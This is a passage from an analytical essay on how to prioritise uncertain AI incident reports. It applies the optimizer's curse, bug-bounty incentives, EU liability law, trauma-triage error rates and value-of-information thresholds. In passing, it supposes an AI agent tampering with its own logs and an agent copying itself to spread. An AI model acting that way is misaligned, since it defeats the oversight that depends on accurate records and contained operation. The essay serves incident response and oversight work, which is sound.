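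A team that is unsure which class to use for a report can rank it under two or three plausible ones. If the report's place in the queue barely changes, the choice of class doesn't matter, but if it moves from last to first, as B might, the team knows which assumption it needs to check.

### Why reports at the top of the queue disappoint

Smith and Winkler's formula was part of a solution to a problem they named the optimizer's curse. When people rank options by noisy estimates, they overestimate the top option on average, even if the individual estimates are unbiased. An option can rank first because it is the best or because its estimate was too high, and choosing the highest estimate selects for both. The winner's curse in auctions is similar, in that the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

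The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose every option has a true value of zero and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1. The highest of three estimates then averages about 0.85, and the highest of 30 averages about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay that quotes a textbook by Russell and Norvig.

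In an incident queue, this could push well-documented cases down the list. If 30 unverified reports each have a true severity of 5, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 2, the highest score will average about 9. About five of the reports will typically rank above a confirmed incident with a severity of 7, even if nobody lied or exaggerated and all five are less serious.

Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the problem with the curse is an overoptimistic estimate of what a choice will achieve, not necessarily a bad choice. If all the reports belong to one class and have equally good evidence, shrinkage reduces the differences between their scores without changing their order. The team should still start with the top report, but expect it to prove less serious than its score suggests.

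A discount can change the ranking when some estimates are noisier than others. In a simulation by titotal, half of 30 charities had estimates with errors four times as large as those of the rest, although the two groups were equally good on average. A simple ranking put a charity from the noisier group on top 93% of the time, and this was usually the wrong choice. Smith and Winkler's correction gave the noisier estimates a weight of 0.2 and the others 0.8. With these weights, the top charity came from the less noisy group about 90% of the time, and the choice between the two groups' top candidates was right about 75% of the time.

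This is the best quantitative support for ranking weakly evidenced reports lower, but it assumes that weakly and strongly evidenced reports are equally severe on average. Serious AI incidents may be harder to document than minor ones, for example if an agent has interfered with its own logs. Weakly evidenced reports would then be more severe on average, and shrinkage would pull their severity estimates towards that higher average.

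The curse also gets weaker when the true values lie far apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this pattern in a correction to their paper, which replaced some figures from a faulty simulation. If a few incidents are vastly worse than the rest, a report at the top is more likely to be one of them. But if a few reports are wildly wrong, as hoaxes are, the curse gets stronger. An incident queue may well contain both, so the right discount for a report of catastrophe depends on whether real catastrophes or extreme errors are more common among such reports. Errors that affect all reports equally do less damage to a ranking. If a monitor overstates every alert by 2 points, all of them look too serious, but their order stays the same.

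Teams will also tend to underestimate the harm in reports at the bottom of the queue. A discount that can only lower scores reduces the overestimates at the top but makes these underestimates worse, whereas shrinkage corrects both. A team could also investigate a few low-ranked reports at random to learn how often it misses something serious and to collect the data it needs to estimate w.

The most alarming score sometimes deserves less concern than a moderately alarming one. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which exceptional success can be a sign of lower merit, because it tends to occur where early luck overwhelms merit. Triage could have a similar problem if a team receives reports through a reliable channel and an unreliable one but cannot tell them apart. Suppose both channels have a class average of 3, and evidence deserves a weight of 0.8 if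 it comes from the reliable channel and 0.2 if it comes from the unreliable one. If nearly all scores of 6 come from the reliable channel, the best estimate for a 6 is about 5.4. If nearly all scores of 10 come from the unreliable channel, the best estimate for a 10 is only about 4.4. Recording each report's channel would let the team avoid discounting the rare 10 from the reliable channel too heavily.

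### Incentives to exaggerate

If a team takes every claim at face value, people who send reports may claim more harm to get its attention. Assigning the same small probability to every unverified claim does little to prevent this. At 1%, an alleged harm of 1,000,000 still has an expected harm of 10,000, far above anything else in the example queue. The probability has to fall as the claims get larger, at least where past reports show that larger claims are less reliable.

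Curl paid reporters $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Brockmeier quotes Stenberg as saying "that's why every report is labeled critical." The project asked reporters to declare their use of AI, banned some of them and publicly shamed others, but poor reports kept arriving in large numbers. It ended the payments at the start of February 2026. The quality of reports recovered within months, but this doesn't prove that money had been the main cause. Stenberg's early data suggested that ending the payments might make little difference, and people's use of AI tools was changing at the same time.

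Researchers also kept exaggerating the severity of flaws after the payments ended. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, reported that the team could quickly assess more than 90% of submissions over the last few years as less than high severity. Researchers who understated a problem were "basically unheard of". By then, the main difficulty was the number of reports. In his weekly report of 24 October 2026, Stenberg wrote that about ten new ones arrived each day and took up most of his week. The project decided to handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where more people could help, and to keep only the more serious ones private.

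This supports correcting for a source's known habit of exaggerating. If a group of reporters overstates severity by 3 points on average, the team can subtract 3 points from their scores, whether or not a particular report has good evidence. Discounting weak evidence has a different benefit, since it encourages reporters to supply more. Curl's reporters now often include a working demonstration of the flaw, which AI tools have made much easier to produce. But a person who sees a commercial AI agent misbehave often cannot supply its logs, because the developer has them.

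### Incentives to withhold evidence

A discount for unresolved attribution rewards a developer for withholding logs that show its system caused an incident. Suppose a report has a severity of 9 and a confidence factor of 0.3 until someone establishes whether the developer's system caused the event, so its discounted score is 2.7. Releasing the logs would raise the score to 9 if they confirm the report, or lower it to 0 if they clear the system. A developer that cares only about keeping the score low will therefore release the logs only if they clear its system.

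A team that understands this incentive can treat a developer's failure to release logs as evidence. Report B, for example, started with a 5% chance of being genuine. Suppose developers release their logs in 80% of the cases where the logs would clear them, and in 10% of the cases where they would not. If the developer has had a fair chance to respond and has released nothing, the probability that the report is genuine rises to about 19% and the expected harm rises from 50 to about 190, so the missing logs are a reason to raise the report's priority.

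Innocent developers may also withhold logs to protect users' privacy or trade secrets. If they release the logs in only 20% of the cases where the logs would clear them, silence raises the probability from 5% to just 5.6%. The inference is strong only if releasing logs is normal and easy. A team could make disclosure easier by letting an independent reviewer inspect the logs in confidence.

European product liability law already puts companies that withhold evidence at a disadvantage in court. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, people claiming compensation must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But they can ask a court for access to relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds, according to a summary by the European Parliament. If the defendant fails to disclose such evidence, courts presume that the product is defective,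 according to a provision quoted by the law firm CMS. The defendant can contest this presumption, but the legal publisher Chambers describes it as a powerful incentive to cooperate. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, according to Mondaq, a legal news service.

These rules are for courts that award compensation, which can take years, so they don't cover what a triage team should do on the first day. They may also leave gaps where several companies share responsibility for an AI system. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the difficulty of dividing that responsibility with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, after a proposed directive on AI liability was withdrawn. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still divided in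 October over whether to bring such rules back. If one company trains a model, another builds an agent with it and a third runs the agent, each may hold only part of the logs, and attribution can remain unresolved if any one of them doesn't share its part.

A triage team could adapt the legal presumption by giving the developer a deadline to produce its logs. The team would apply a discount for uncertain attribution in the meantime, but remove it if the developer missed the deadline without a good reason. The rule would have to cover logs that the developer never kept, at least where good practice required them, because otherwise a developer could keep the discount by recording less.

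## Trauma triage and the acceptance of false alarms

Ambulance crews also rank cases on poor evidence, but emergency medicine has mostly rejected lowering a case's priority because it is uncertain. When a crew suspects a serious injury but can't confirm it, they take the patient to the better-equipped hospital. Trauma systems accept that many of these patients will turn out to have minor injuries. Researchers have measured how often this policy fails and how much it costs.

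### How ambulance crews choose a hospital

A trauma centre is a hospital that keeps surgeons, staff and equipment ready for severe injuries. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer et al., 2022) cites a study in which seriously injured adults were 20% less likely to die in hospital at top-level trauma centres than at ordinary hospitals. Most injured people don't need such a centre, so ambulance crews have to pick out the few who do, usually within minutes and without a scan.

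The US guideline that Newgard and colleagues present divides its criteria into red and yellow. The red criteria indicate a high risk of serious injury and cover visible injuries, such as bleeding that needs a tourniquet, and signs such as very low blood pressure or an inability to follow commands. A patient who meets any one of them should go to the highest-level trauma centre in reach. The yellow criteria indicate a moderate risk and cover how the injury happened, such as a fall from more than 10 feet, and the crew's judgement. Patients who meet only yellow criteria should also go to a trauma centre, but it need not be the highest level.

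Many yellow criteria are indirect evidence of serious injury. Someone who climbs out of a car in which another passenger died may look unhurt, but the death alone is enough to send them to a trauma centre. The expert panel relies on such criteria because visible injuries and vital signs identify fewer than half of seriously injured patients.

A normal blood pressure reading also gives little reassurance. In pooled studies, 19% of seriously injured patients had a systolic blood pressure below 90, compared with about 5% of other patients. In *Prospective Validation of the National Field Triage Guidelines*, a study of 53,487 ambulance patients by Newgard's research group, 3.1% had a serious injury. Given that rate, a systolic pressure of 90 or more lowers the chance of serious injury only to about 2.7%.

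The American College of Surgeons' *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients*, a one-page version for crews, lists risk factors to consider when no other criterion applies. It then gives a rule for doubtful cases: "If concerned, take to a trauma center." One factor is suspicion of child abuse. According to Newgard and colleagues, the panel added it because abuse can be hard to diagnose, its signs can be subtle, and its consequences can be devastating.

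This rule applies when the crew has examined the patient and found some reason for concern, even a weak one. It doesn't require crews to take every uncertain case to a trauma centre. They can rarely rule out a serious injury, yet they take most patients to ordinary hospitals.

### Two errors and their denominators

Undertriage means giving a serious case too low a priority, and overtriage means giving a minor case too high a priority. To count these errors, researchers usually classify a patient as seriously injured if their Injury Severity Score, which hospital staff calculate after diagnosis, is 16 or more.

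Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*, studied a related decision, which was whether to call a hospital's trauma team for an arriving patient. The team is a group of specialists who prepare to treat the patient together. The 2,217 patients fall into four groups:

| | Serious injury | Minor or moderate injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma team called | 166 (correct) | 154 (overtriage) | 320 |
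| Trauma team not called | 228 (undertriage) | 1,669 (correct) | 1,897 |
| Total | 394 | 1,823 | 2,217 |

Chen and colleagues report 12% undertriage and 48% overtriage. They divide each error by the number of patients who received the same decision, but other studies divide by the number who had the same kind of injury. The choice changes the results completely:

| Error | Share of patients with the same decision | Share of patients with the same kind of injury |
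|---|---|---|
| Undertriage | 228 of 1,897 = 12% | 228 of 394 = 58% |
| Overtriage | 154 of 320 = 48% | 154 of 1,823 = 8% |

The protocol misses few patients but raises many false alarms by the first method, while by the second it misses most of the seriously injured and raises few false alarms.

Düsing, Hagebusch and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation*, argue that undertriage should be measured as a share of seriously injured patients, since patients with minor injuries can't be undertriaged. At their 12 German and Swiss trauma centres, crews failed to call the trauma team for 40 of 261 seriously injured patients, or 15.3%. Those 40 patients make up only 1.4% of the 2,780 for whom nobody called the team. An AI incident team could likewise make its miss rate look low by reporting missed incidents as a share of all the reports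 it ranked low, because most of those reports would be minor.

From here on, undertriage means the share of serious cases that staff missed, and overtriage means the share of non-serious cases that they treated as serious, unless a different denominator is stated. Medical papers often report sensitivity (100% minus undertriage) and specificity (100% minus overtriage) instead.

### Targets that few systems meet

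In 2014 the American College of Surgeons tightened its targets to less than 5% undertriage and at most 25–35% overtriage, according to *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU* (Braken, Amsler and Gross, 2018). The overtriage target is looser because undertriage is associated with more deaths, while overtriage mainly wastes resources.

US field triage has met its target for overtriage but missed the stricter target for undertriage. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* (Kang, Jung and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study by Newgard's group that found a sensitivity of 85.8% and a specificity of 68.7%. Undertriage was therefore 14%, almost three times the target, and overtriage was 31%. A prospective study by Newgard's group found 34% undertriage and 12% overtriage. Sensitivity was 87.4% for children but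 only 51.8% for older adults, who can suffer serious injuries in falls that look harmless.

Results elsewhere are often worse. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) examined 281,268 injured adults in Ontario and found that 63.5% of those with severe injuries first went to a hospital that wasn't a trauma centre. Some of these patients lived far from a trauma centre, and some probably made their own way to hospital. *Adherence to national trauma triage criteria in Norway* (Hoås, Majeed and colleagues, 2024) reports that Norwegian studies have found overtriage of 55% to 91.5%.

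Chen and colleagues write that no inclusive trauma system in the world currently keeps both undertriage within the recommended limits and overtriage at an acceptable level. *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems* does cite one nationwide study with undertriage below 5%, but such a figure is hard to interpret without its denominator. *Trauma team activation and triage of severely injured patients* (Lapidus, Bäckström and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Swedish validation study of new criteria put undertriage at 5–7% by one method and 49% by the other.

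Changing the criteria usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Braken and colleagues studied 1,378 patients treated by a Swiss trauma team, 326 of them seriously injured, and calculated what would have happened under different lists of criteria.

| Criteria for calling the team | Overtriage | Undertriage |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 913 of 1,052 (86.8%) | 15 of 326 (4.6%) |
| Without the criterion for car and truck passengers | 656 of 1,052 (62.4%) | 23 of 326 (7.1%) |
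| Full list, but with a stricter criterion for reduced consciousness | 885 of 1,052 (84.1%) | 24 of 326 (7.4%) |

The criterion for car and truck passengers applied to people in serious crashes, whatever their visible injuries. Dropping it would have avoided 257 false alarms but missed eight more patients. Calling the team only for deeply unconscious patients, rather than anyone with a modest loss of consciousness, would have avoided only 28 false alarms and missed nine more patients.

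Better criteria help only if staff apply them. At the Swiss hospital, 80 of the 406 seriously injured patients arrived without anyone calling the team, though 72 of them met at least one criterion. When Ontario introduced new criteria in 2015, undertriage immediately fell by 15% relative to its previous level, then rose by 2.4% a year, which undid most of the gain within five years. Tillmann and colleagues suggest that crews gradually went back to using their own impressions of who was badly hurt to decide which patients to transport. They recommend regular feedback on past decisions. An AI incident team would need this too if it adopted a rule that went against its intuitions.

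### The probability that justifies a serious response

How many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case? The answer depends on the costs of the two errors. Let Co be the cost of overtriage, Cu the cost of undertriage, and p the probability that a case is serious. If staff treat the case as serious, they make an error with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × Co. If they treat it as minor, the expected cost is p × Cu. Treating it as serious is the cheaper choice when

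p × Cu > (1 − p) × Co,

which rearranges to

p > Co / (Co + Cu).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. As undertriage becomes more costly relative to overtriage, the threshold falls:

| Overtriages considered as bad as one undertriage | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

A team that responds fully to any incident with more than a 5% chance of being serious treats a missed serious incident as 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

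The threshold can settle questions like the Swiss hospital's. Dropping the criterion for car and truck passengers affects 265 patients (the 257 false alarms and the eight serious cases), of whom 3% were seriously injured. The stricter consciousness criterion affects 37 patients, of whom 24% were seriously injured. With a threshold of 5%, the hospital should drop the passenger criterion but keep calling the team for those 37 patients. The two changes increase undertriage by almost the same amount, but only the first avoids enough false alarms to justify the increase.

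A low threshold also explains why weak signs can be enough. One of the US panel's statistical tests for adding a criterion was whether the sign was at least twice as common in seriously injured patients as in others. If 3.1% of all patients are seriously injured, a sign that just passes this test raises the probability to 6%. That is above a 5% threshold, even though the patient very likely has no serious injury. Ground-level falls in older adults are a weaker sign, 1.2 to 1.9 times as common among the seriously injured, which would raise the probability to between 3.7% and 5.7%. The panel worried that including every such fall would cause overtriage, so it left these cases to the crew's judgement and required a significant blow to the head.

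In the earlier example, a full response to report B, the screenshot, wastes 60 if the report is false. If the report is real, ignoring it saves the 60 but allows a harm of 1,000, a net loss of 940. The threshold for a full response is therefore 60 / (60 + 940) = 6%, just above the team's best guess of 5%. For report C, with a harm of 100, the threshold is 60%, above its known probability of 50%. If B's alleged harm were 10,000, its threshold would fall to 0.6%, and the same screenshot would justify a full response.

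The formula also compares expected harm with the burden of responding, so uncertainty itself doesn't raise priority. A patient with a 10% chance of serious injury goes to the same hospital as a patient with a 90% chance because both are above the threshold. If the hospital had only one free operating theatre and both patients would benefit equally from surgery if seriously injured, the patient with the 90% chance should get it. Trauma triage is therefore a good argument against discounting an uncertain report when there is capacity to respond, but not for putting that report ahead of an equally severe confirmed one.

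### Why a 5% target differs from a 5% threshold

The College's 5% target limits the share of seriously injured patients whom the system misses. This is different from a 5% threshold, under which a crew should treat a patient as serious if the probability of serious injury is above 5%. A system can follow that threshold perfectly and still miss far more than 5% of its serious cases.

The prospective US study's rates imply that 31 of every 1,000 patients are seriously injured. The guideline flags 139 patients, of whom about 21 are seriously injured. The other 10 are among the 861 patients it does not flag.

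| Group | Patients | Seriously injured | Probability of serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the guideline | 139 | about 21 | 15% |
| Not flagged | 861 | about 10 | 1.2% |

With a 5% threshold, crews should take everyone in the first group to a trauma centre and nobody in the second. They would then miss about a third of the seriously injured, although every decision was correct given what they knew.

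To reach the 5% target without better information, crews would have to transport about 85% of the second group too, and overtriage would rise to 87%. That would make sense only if one missed patient were as bad as about 80 false alarms. It would also exceed the College's overtriage target, so a system can meet both targets only if crews get better at telling serious injuries from minor ones.

An AI incident team that copied the 5% target would face the same difficulty. If many serious incidents look exactly like minor ones at first, the team can keep undertriage below 5% only by responding to nearly everything.

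### The cost of extra false alarms

In a 2016 analysis, researchers estimated the cost of missing fewer patients. They used data on 79,937 injured adults in six regions of the western United States to compare three strategies by cost per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health).

| Strategy | Undertriage | Overtriage | Cost per extra quality-adjusted life year |
|---|---|---|---|
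| Moderate sensitivity | 28.8% | 33.5% | Baseline |
| Practice at the time | 12.8% | 36.0% | $88,000 |
| High sensitivity | 1.4% | 82.9% | $1,317,333 |

The study's cutoff for worthwhile spending was $100,000. Existing practice fell below it, and the high-sensitivity strategy was far above it. Moving from moderate sensitivity to existing practice saved 5.2 lives a year for about $780,000, or $150,000 per life. Moving on to high sensitivity would save another 3.7 lives for $8.78 million, or $2.4 million per life. The second step would cost more because it would send most patients with minor injuries to trauma centres, whereas the first barely increased overtriage.

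In an English analysis, the choice of triage rule depended heavily on how much the health service would pay per quality-adjusted life year. At the lower end of the usual range, a rule that caught only 28.4% of serious injuries was cost-effective. Towards the upper end, at about £30,000, the best rule caught 87.5%. The choice also depended on the cost of admitting a patient to a major trauma centre and on whether such centres help patients with moderate injuries.

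These results show that each further reduction in undertriage costs more than the last and that a system can go too far, but they don't refute the policy of sending doubtful cases to a trauma centre. *Optimal approach to improving trauma triage decisions* distinguishes between lowering doctors' thresholds, so that they transfer patients on weaker suspicion, and training doctors to recognise serious injuries better. Lowering the threshold always adds false alarms, whereas better recognition can reduce both false alarms and undertriage. For AI incidents, keeping complete activity logs would likewise improve recognition.

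### When false alarms cost lives

On an ordinary day, overtriage uses extra money and staff time. After a disaster it may lead to deaths, because patients with minor injuries can occupy the surgeons and operating theatres that others urgently need. Newgard and colleagues state that the US field guideline is not intended for mass-casualty events, so the advice to take a patient to a trauma centre "if concerned" doesn't apply to them.

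Much of the evidence comes from bombings, the most common deliberate cause of mass-casualty disasters (Frykberg 2002, *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*). An analysis of major bombings found that the share of critically injured survivors who died rose almost linearly with overtriage, which statistically accounted for about 85% of the variation in this death rate.

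However, a correlation across bombings can't show that overtriage caused the deaths. A larger bomb may kill more of the critically injured and create chaos in which rescuers send everyone to the nearest hospital. Overtriage and mortality would then rise together even if overtriage did no harm.

Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong (2007), in *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?*, used a computer simulation to test the claim that overtriage causes more deaths. They modelled individual patients, triage accuracy, hospitals' treatment capacity, treatment times and the rising risk of death for critically injured patients who waited. In the model, overtriage could increase deaths, reduce them or make no difference. For most events, triage accuracy mattered less than the number of critical patients relative to treatment capacity.

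A simplified example shows how all three results can occur. Suppose 10 people are critically injured and the hospital can treat 20 patients in the first hour.

| Patients sent | Critical patients treated in the first hour |
|---|---|
| 8 critical, 2 minor | 8 |
| 10 critical, 0 minor | 10 |
| 10 critical, 10 minor | 10 |
| 10 critical, 30 minor | about 5, if staff cannot tell them apart on arrival |

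If rescuers send too few people to the hospital, they leave behind two critical patients whom a more generous rule would save. The ten minor patients in the third row do no harm because the hospital has room for them, but the 30 minor patients in the fourth row fill half the places that critical patients need.

Armstrong, Frykberg and other surgeons disagreed with the simulation's message and defended the link between overtriage and deaths in *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality? The Evidence Says Yes* (2008). The two positions are partly compatible. If major bombings usually overwhelm hospitals, overtriage would be deadly in most historical cases but harmless where hospitals have spare capacity.

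This means that Co, the harm from a false alarm in the threshold formula, isn't fixed. It is small while a team has spare capacity and grows once each false alarm delays a real case. Suppose a missed case does 950 units of harm. If a false alarm does 50, the threshold is 5%, but if overload raises that harm to 950 as well, the threshold becomes 50%. An AI incident team should therefore be more selective when it is overloaded with alerts than in a quiet week, even if the evidence for each report is equally strong.

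### How far the comparison with AI incidents holds

The threshold formula works in any field, but trauma systems have much better numbers to put into it. Hospitals have treated very large numbers of injured people and usually learn within days how serious each injury was. A crew's estimate of 5% can therefore be based on thousands of similar patients, whereas the 5% for report B is a guess.

Because serious incidents are rare, an AI incident team would also find it hard to check its own performance. Suppose a team receives 200 reports a year, of which 3%, or six, are serious. If its true undertriage rate is 30%, it still has a 12% chance of missing none of the six that year. To be 95% confident that its undertriage rate was below 5%, it would need to catch about 59 serious incidents in a row, which would take about ten years. Even this assumes that the team eventually learns whether each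 report it ranked low was serious.

Hospitals can also correct an overtriage quickly. Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*, observe that emergency departments may have high overtriage partly because rapid imaging lets staff downgrade a patient soon after arrival. The false alarm then takes up a scan and a short stay. With a false alarm about an AI agent, engineers can spend days reconstructing what the agent did, and they may never resolve the alarm if the logs are incomplete. Slow confirmation increases Co, which is a reason for a higher threshold.

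Slow confirmation can also increase Cu, because a mistaken low ranking may take longer to discover. Düsing and colleagues found that 5% of the seriously injured patients whom crews had undertriaged died within 48 hours, compared with 10% of those for whom crews had called the team. The undertriaged patients had less severe injuries on average, and the same medical staff treated them at the same trauma centres, so the hospital had a second chance to notice the mistake. An AI incident report at the bottom of a queue gets a second examination only if someone schedules one.

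Digital symptom checkers, which Nguyen and colleagues also discuss, do a kind of triage that is closer to reading an incident report. They give advice based only on what users type, without a physical examination and often without a medical history. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that remote triage will probably need to be risk-averse for this reason. But caution only partly makes up for missing information. Symptom checkers tend to be more cautious than health professionals, yet in one evaluation they still missed 40% of emergencies.

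The harm from an AI incident may also be shared. An undertriaged patient is one person, but a faulty AI system may be running at many companies at once. Shared harm is a strong reason to act on weak evidence when the cost of the response doesn't grow with the number of users, because the threshold for acting depends on the ratio of that cost to the harm averted. Suppose pausing the agent in report B for an hour would cost one customer 2 in lost service and avert 100 of harm if the report is real. The pause is worthwhile if the probability that the report is real is above 2%. If ten customers use the agent and all have the same fault, the pause costs 20 and averts 1,000, so the threshold is still 2%. But if engineers can repair the fault for everyone at a fixed cost of 60, the threshold for making the repair falls from 6% to 0.6% when the harm it would avert rises from 1,000 to 10,000.

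Error rates would also be a worse measure of success for AI incidents if a few incidents cause most of the harm. Suppose 19 serious incidents cause 100 units of harm each and one causes 10,000. Missing any one of the 20 counts as 5% undertriage, but missing the largest means missing 84% of the harm. An AI incident team might be especially likely to miss a large incident if the incident involved a new kind of failure that matched none of the team's criteria. The team should therefore track how much harm its missed incidents caused, as well as how many it missed.

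Trauma systems have also tested using more than one level of response, a compromise that needs less precise estimates. Hoås and colleagues cite a study of a Norwegian hospital where undertriage fell from 28.4% to 19.1% after the hospital introduced a smaller trauma team for less clear-cut cases, then rose again when it returned to a single team. A smaller response would suit report B too, since the team's best guess of 5% is below the 6% required for a full response but well above the 2% required for an hour's pause.

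## When an uncertain report should be investigated first

An investigation is another small response, and it can help the team decide whether a larger one is worth making. Two reports with the same expected harm may therefore deserve different priorities, because investigating one would improve the team's decision more than investigating the other. Decision theorists call this benefit the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning a fact before choosing instead of choosing now.

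### What an answer is worth

Based on the team's best guesses, none of the three reports justifies a full response, which costs 60. Without an investigation, the team therefore does not respond and gains nothing. An investigation costs 5 and lets the team respond only if the report is real.

| Report | Gain from responding if real | Probability | Expected gain from an answer | Gain after paying 5 |
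|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none (10 − 60 is negative) | 100% | 0 | none |
| B | 1,000 − 60 = 940 | 5% | 47 | 42 |
| C | 100 − 60 = 40 | 50% | 20 | 15 |

Report B, the screenshot, should go first, although its expected harm is no higher than C's, because the team would carry out a full response to it much less often. A full response to C would use 60 units half the time, or 30 on average, which offsets most of the 50 units of harm the team expects to avert. The team would carry out a full response to B only one time in 20, using 3 units on average.

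B goes first because an answer about it is worth more, since a real B would justify a response many times over. Doubt alone doesn't explain the order. C is more doubtful in the everyday sense, as it is equally likely to be real or not. If B alleged a harm of 50 instead of 1,000, no finding could justify spending 60 on a response, and an investigation would be worth nothing however poor the evidence was.

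The value of an answer also changes with the probability. For B, it is highest at the 6% threshold, where the expected losses from responding wrongly and ignoring wrongly are equal, because the team has the least reason there to prefer either choice.

| Probability that B is real | Best choice without investigating | Net gain from investigating first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Ignore | −4 |
| 1% | Ignore | 4 |
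| 5% | Ignore | 42 |
| 6% | Either | 51 |
| 20% | Respond | 43 |
| 50% | Respond | 25 |
| 90% | Respond | 1 |

The width of the team's range for B, from 0.1% to 20%, adds nothing to the 42. A team that knew that exactly 5% of such screenshots were genuine would gain just as much from checking this one. A wide range matters only for later reports. Suppose again that there is a 75% chance that the rate is 0.1% and a 25% chance that it is 19.7%. If the team learned that the lower rate was correct, it could stop investigating such screenshots and save about 3 units per report on average. A single investigation would not settle the rate, but a few dozen might.

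### The thresholds for testing and treating

Doctors face the same three options when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease. They can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. Pauker and Kassirer derived two probabilities that separate these options in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test if it is between the two. The thresholds depend on how reliable and risky the test is, and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

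For report B, let p be the probability that the screenshot is genuine. The net gains are

- ignore: 0
- investigate, then respond if real: 940p − 5
- respond at once: 1,000p − 60

Investigating beats ignoring when 940p is more than 5, so the lower threshold is 5/940, or about 0.5%. Responding at once beats investigating when 1,000p − 60 is more than 940p − 5, so the upper threshold is 55/60, or about 92%. The upper threshold is high because investigating first loses only 5 and saves 60 whenever the report is false, so it is better than responding at once unless the chance of a false report is below one in 12.

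Most of the team's range for B lies between these thresholds. Colleagues who put the probability at 1%, 5% and 20% would disagree about whether to make a full response now, but they should all agree to investigate. Only someone who put it below 0.5% would have a reason to drop the report.

This assumes that delaying action to investigate doesn't reduce the harm the team can avert. If the delay reduces it by 10%, investigating a real report averts 900 rather than 1,000, and the net gain becomes 840p − 5. Setting this equal to 1,000p − 60 gives 160p = 55, so the upper threshold falls to about 34%. The lower threshold hardly changes.

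| Harm forfeited by the delay | Investigate between | Respond at once above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% and 92% | 92% |
| 10% | 0.6% and 34% | 34% |
| 50% | 1.1% and 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 90% | never | 6% |

If investigating would take so long that more than about 86% of the harm could no longer be prevented, it is never the best choice, and the team has to either ignore the report or respond based on what it already knows. Teams should therefore act on weaker evidence when an incident is moving fast, even if an investigation could establish the facts with little effort.

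A temporary measure can limit harm during the investigation. In the earlier example, pausing the agent for an hour caused a loss of 2 units but averted 100 units of harm if the report was real. Those 100 units are the 10% that would be lost to the delay. At a probability of 5%, the net gain is 37 if the agent keeps running during the investigation and 40 if it is paused first. Pausing also returns the upper threshold to 88%.

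### Too many reports to investigate

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, often can't investigate every incident that deserves it. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) cites earlier research in which large organisations saw up to 232 incidents a day and never resolved 51% of them. Software projects receive similar numbers of reports. *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites about 91 bug reports a day for the programming tool Eclipse and about 300 for Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. With backlogs this large, a low rank may mean nobody ever looks at the report.

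Freitas and colleagues describe the system that Microsoft uses to rank incidents for tens of thousands of customers. It tries to decide how urgently an analyst should look at each incident, not whether the incident is real. The system breaks each incident into features, such as the detector that raised the alert, the method of attack and the importance of the machine. It gives more weight to rare features, and less to a feature each time it repeats. Expert reviewers endorsed 92.8% of its top-ten placements at 1,000 organisations. After the launch, analysts opened alert details 17.5% more often than when the queue was in order of severity. Both results cover only the top of the queue, so they can't show how many serious incidents the system left at the bottom.

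The system ignores any new feature until its next training round, so that unfamiliar data can't push an incident up the queue arbitrarily. Training runs daily, and afterwards the same feature may count heavily because it is rare. Under the published formula, before any manual adjustment, a feature that occurred once in a million incidents has about 19 times the weight of one that occurred in half of them. Ignoring new features for a day probably does little harm, but an AI incident team that revised its categories once a year would ignore a new kind of failure for much longer.

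A team that can't investigate every report should rank them by expected gain per hour of work. If B and C take equally long to investigate, B should go first because its expected gain is 47 and C's is 20. B stays first only if its investigation takes less than 2.35 times as long as C's. If reconstructing what the agent did in B takes four times as long as checking the familiar type of failure in C, C should go first.

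### What queueing research adds

Queueing theorists have studied how to rank cases when nobody is sure which ones are important. In the simplest model, each case's type is known and the best order follows the cμ rule, which ranks cases by the harm done per hour of waiting divided by the hours they take to serve, highest first. *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities* (Argon and Ziya, 2009) extends the problem to uncertain types by giving each case a probability of being the important type. If the harm from waiting grows steadily with time, ranking cases by this probability works better than sorting them into any fixed number of priority classes.

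This supports weighting reports that allege the same harm by their probability. The result changes when the harm from delay accelerates. In simulations where this harm grew with the square of the waiting time, ranking by probability performed poorly, while a simple division into two classes did well, probably because a strict ranking makes the least probable cases wait extremely long. If harm equals the square of the wait in days, two reports that wait ten days and zero days produce a total of 100, while two that each wait five days produce 50. An agent that copies itself or spreads to new customers could cause this kind of accelerating harm, and an improbable report about it should then move up the queue as it ages.

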